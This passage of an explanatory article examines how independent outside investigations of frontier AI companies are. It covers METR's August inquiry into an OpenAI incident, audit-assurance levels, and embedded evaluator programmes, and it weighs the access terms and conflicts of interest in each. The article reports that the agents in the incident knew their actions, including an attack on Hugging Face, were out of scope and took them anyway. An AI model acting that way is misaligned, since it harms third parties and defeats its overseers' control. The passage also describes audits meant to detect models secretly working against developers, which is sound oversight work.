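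The admission suggests which way any bias would run. If concern about access changed the report, it probably made the wording milder or led the investigators to accept a redaction they might otherwise have fought. METR also has a lot of access to lose. Its website lists, within a month of each other, a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, written testimony to the US Senate about the Hugging Face incident, and a review of part of an Anthropic risk report. METR has only a handful of companies to study, so it risks more by offending one than an accountant with hundreds of possible clients would.

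#### Was it independent?

Critics of the August terms objected most to OpenAI's control over them. The Indian Express pointed out that the company had dictated the terms, confined the inquiry to about a week of activity and admitted the researchers for only a few days. Some readers argued that nobody in another industry would call a report independent if its subject had chosen the dates and data and could edit the text. On this view, OpenAI got credit for openness without the risk, and the investigators should have publicly withdrawn when they couldn't investigate how the behaviour began.

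The investigators say that OpenAI was forthcoming and that the arrangement set a good precedent. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, unredacted as far as they could tell, while its own inquiry was still under way. One investigator wrote, in a thread archived by The Code, that they had mapped out the overall story and understood the agents' reasoning fairly well on some important topics.

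No law obliged OpenAI to admit outside investigators, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat from Virginia, complained to The Indian Express that reporting such incidents is still voluntary for companies. If the three had walked out, the public would have had only OpenAI's own report, which covered the full two months in less depth. Walking out might have won better terms for later investigators, but only if other evaluators had also refused.

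The report suggests that the terms restricted which questions the investigators could address more than they softened the findings. It states that the agents knew their actions were out of scope and took them anyway, a finding that a company with full editorial control would have been tempted to remove. The criticism that the terms narrowed the investigation is much stronger, because readers learned a great deal about what the agents did in one week but almost nothing about whether OpenAI's training makes similar behavior likely to recur.

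### Publishing the evidence

A month after the report, Cotra (2026) proposed in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that investigators should practise "evidence transparency", which means publishing as much as possible of the evidence behind their conclusions. Outside scientists would still have to trust that an investigator wasn't lying, but they could judge for themselves whether it had interpreted the evidence well.

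She gives three reasons. First, companies need to know what their competitors do about safety in enough detail to copy it. Sharing this privately is socially and legally difficult, so they mostly learn it from public documents. Second, publication lets scientists from outside the industry contribute. They would suffer from a catastrophe but gain much less than a company's employees from moving fast, so they might strike a different balance between safety and speed. Third, publication lets people check the investigators' work. If investigators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a friendly investigator without anyone noticing.

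The first reason depends on rivals benefiting from what they copy, whereas copying is usually the concern about leakage. This works for a method of monitoring agents, but less well for details of a training run, which may show a rival how to make its models more capable as well as safer.

Cotra is also sceptical of plans to "verify" what companies say about safety. She thinks their claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. An auditor cannot check a company's statement that it takes the risk seriously, for example. She therefore thinks investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence, much as scientists do.

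She accepts that perfect transparency is impossible, and notes that the August report described its methods but left out the prompts she and her colleagues gave their AI agents. Even so, she thinks a careful reader can interpret the report about as well as she can. That may be true of the evidence it contains, but readers have thirty excerpts of raw reasoning, about one for every 43 transcripts, and have to trust her and her colleagues to have picked typical ones. They also can't see the redacted details of how OpenAI trained the model. Evidence transparency is weakest on what caused the behaviour, because the records that would show the cause are among those a company most wants to protect.

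### Grading the access

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper by Brundage and colleagues, argues that public transparency alone can't close the gap between what companies know and what outsiders can check, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. It proposes giving auditors deep, secure access and using a scale to tell the public how thorough each audit was. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1, which covers time-limited audits of particular systems, to AAL-4, which involves continuous checking designed to withstand deception by the company.

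The level matters most when an audit finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. A clean result lowers that chance only to 15% if the audit was brief and would find such a problem 30% of the time, but to about 2% if the audit was much deeper and would find it 90% of the time. Both auditors could truthfully publish the sentence "we found no serious problem", so a reader needs to know which kind of audit it was. The August investigation would probably rank near the bottom of such a scale, since it was short and depended on OpenAI for its data.

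A grade can't show whether the auditor used its access well. An auditor that is incompetent, or that wants its contract renewed, can spend a year inside a company and miss problems that a better one would find quickly. Cotra's proposal addresses this problem, and the assurance levels address evidence that nobody can publish, so a company could reasonably be asked for both a stated level of access and all the evidence that can safely be published.

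Evaluators have also tried to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators, has issued a standard called AEF-1 that covers access, independence and transparency. A shared minimum could reduce the pressure that Wijk and colleagues described. A company can replace a single evaluator that insists on better terms with a more accommodating one, but not if all the competent evaluators refuse the same terms. There are few enough competent evaluators that they could coordinate in this way. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), which represents the large developers, said that few outside organisations could carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards led to inconsistent research designs.

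### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match it. An evaluator who stays for months can notice things that a visitor with questions agreed in advance would not think to ask about.

Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Accenture therefore has more to lose by displeasing Anthropic than METR had by displeasing OpenAI. A group of evaluators published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should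 have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic says that standards for access, reporting and funding are still unsettled, and is discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

OpenAI announced its programme with four organisations on 16 November. The table draws on the terms thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and on Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

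| Assessor | What it will examine | A notable limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | It can't publish results about models used only inside the company |
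| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. METR can set its own priorities within the training run and test saved versions of the model from different stages, neither of which it could do in August. It may therefore learn something about how misbehaviour arises in training, a subject the August terms excluded.

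But this differs from what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, argued that in a truly independent investigation the company wouldn't have the final say on so much of what is investigated, or set different terms for each assessor.

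#### Talking to employees

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This improves on the August terms, which let OpenAI cut non-public information without that exception. Both sets of terms let investigators explain how redactions affect their conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees say. Apollo can't publish information from its conversations with them unless it can establish the information independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, and readers can then draw the usual inference from the refusal. OpenAI could avoid some of those refusals by keeping the best-informed people off the approved list, though Apollo could report that too if it knew whom OpenAI had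 left off.

An employee who isn't on the list can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, so the channel is nearly useless for reporting a problem in confidence. Staff had particular reason to be careful, because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with the August investigation.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, according to the company's account in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were accused of sharing it with an outside safety organisation. The three believe that this was a pretext and that OpenAI dismissed them for their safety advocacy. OpenAI denies this and says that there was a further breach of trust. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the evidence. Even if the dismissals were justified,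 an employee who saw them happen will hesitate to tell an assessor anything that might turn out to be confidential.

One of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already publicly promised employee-like access. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise. Altman had made only a weak commitment, because he named no date, evaluator or list of systems that evaluators could see, so OpenAI can describe the programme as a first step.

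### The accord's auditors

OpenAI also says the programme supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Under the accord, its six signatories are to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. thezvi thinks it plausible that the four agreements meet OpenAI's obligations, but points out that none of them covers whether the company follows its own safety rules and commitments.

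People usually expect an auditor to compare what a company did with what it was supposed to do, whereas an assessor such as METR looks for problems that nobody has defined in advance. An audit can be easier to judge from outside, because the auditor can publish a plain answer, such as whether the company ran the tests it promised before using a model internally, without revealing much of the evidence. But the answer is less informative when the rule is vague, because a company that promises "appropriate" testing can pass the audit with whatever testing it chose to do.

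The companies may also struggle to find suitable auditors in time. Few specialists know these systems well, and several already work with the companies as assessors. Large consultancies have more staff, but they may also sell AI products with the company they are examining, as in the Accenture partnership. The accord is voluntary, so a company that hires a weak auditor, or gives a good one little access, faces no penalty beyond criticism.

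A court can order a company to produce records that a voluntary investigation did not cover. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro. He has yet to prove this. One question the August investigators were not allowed to pursue was whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce the relevant records.
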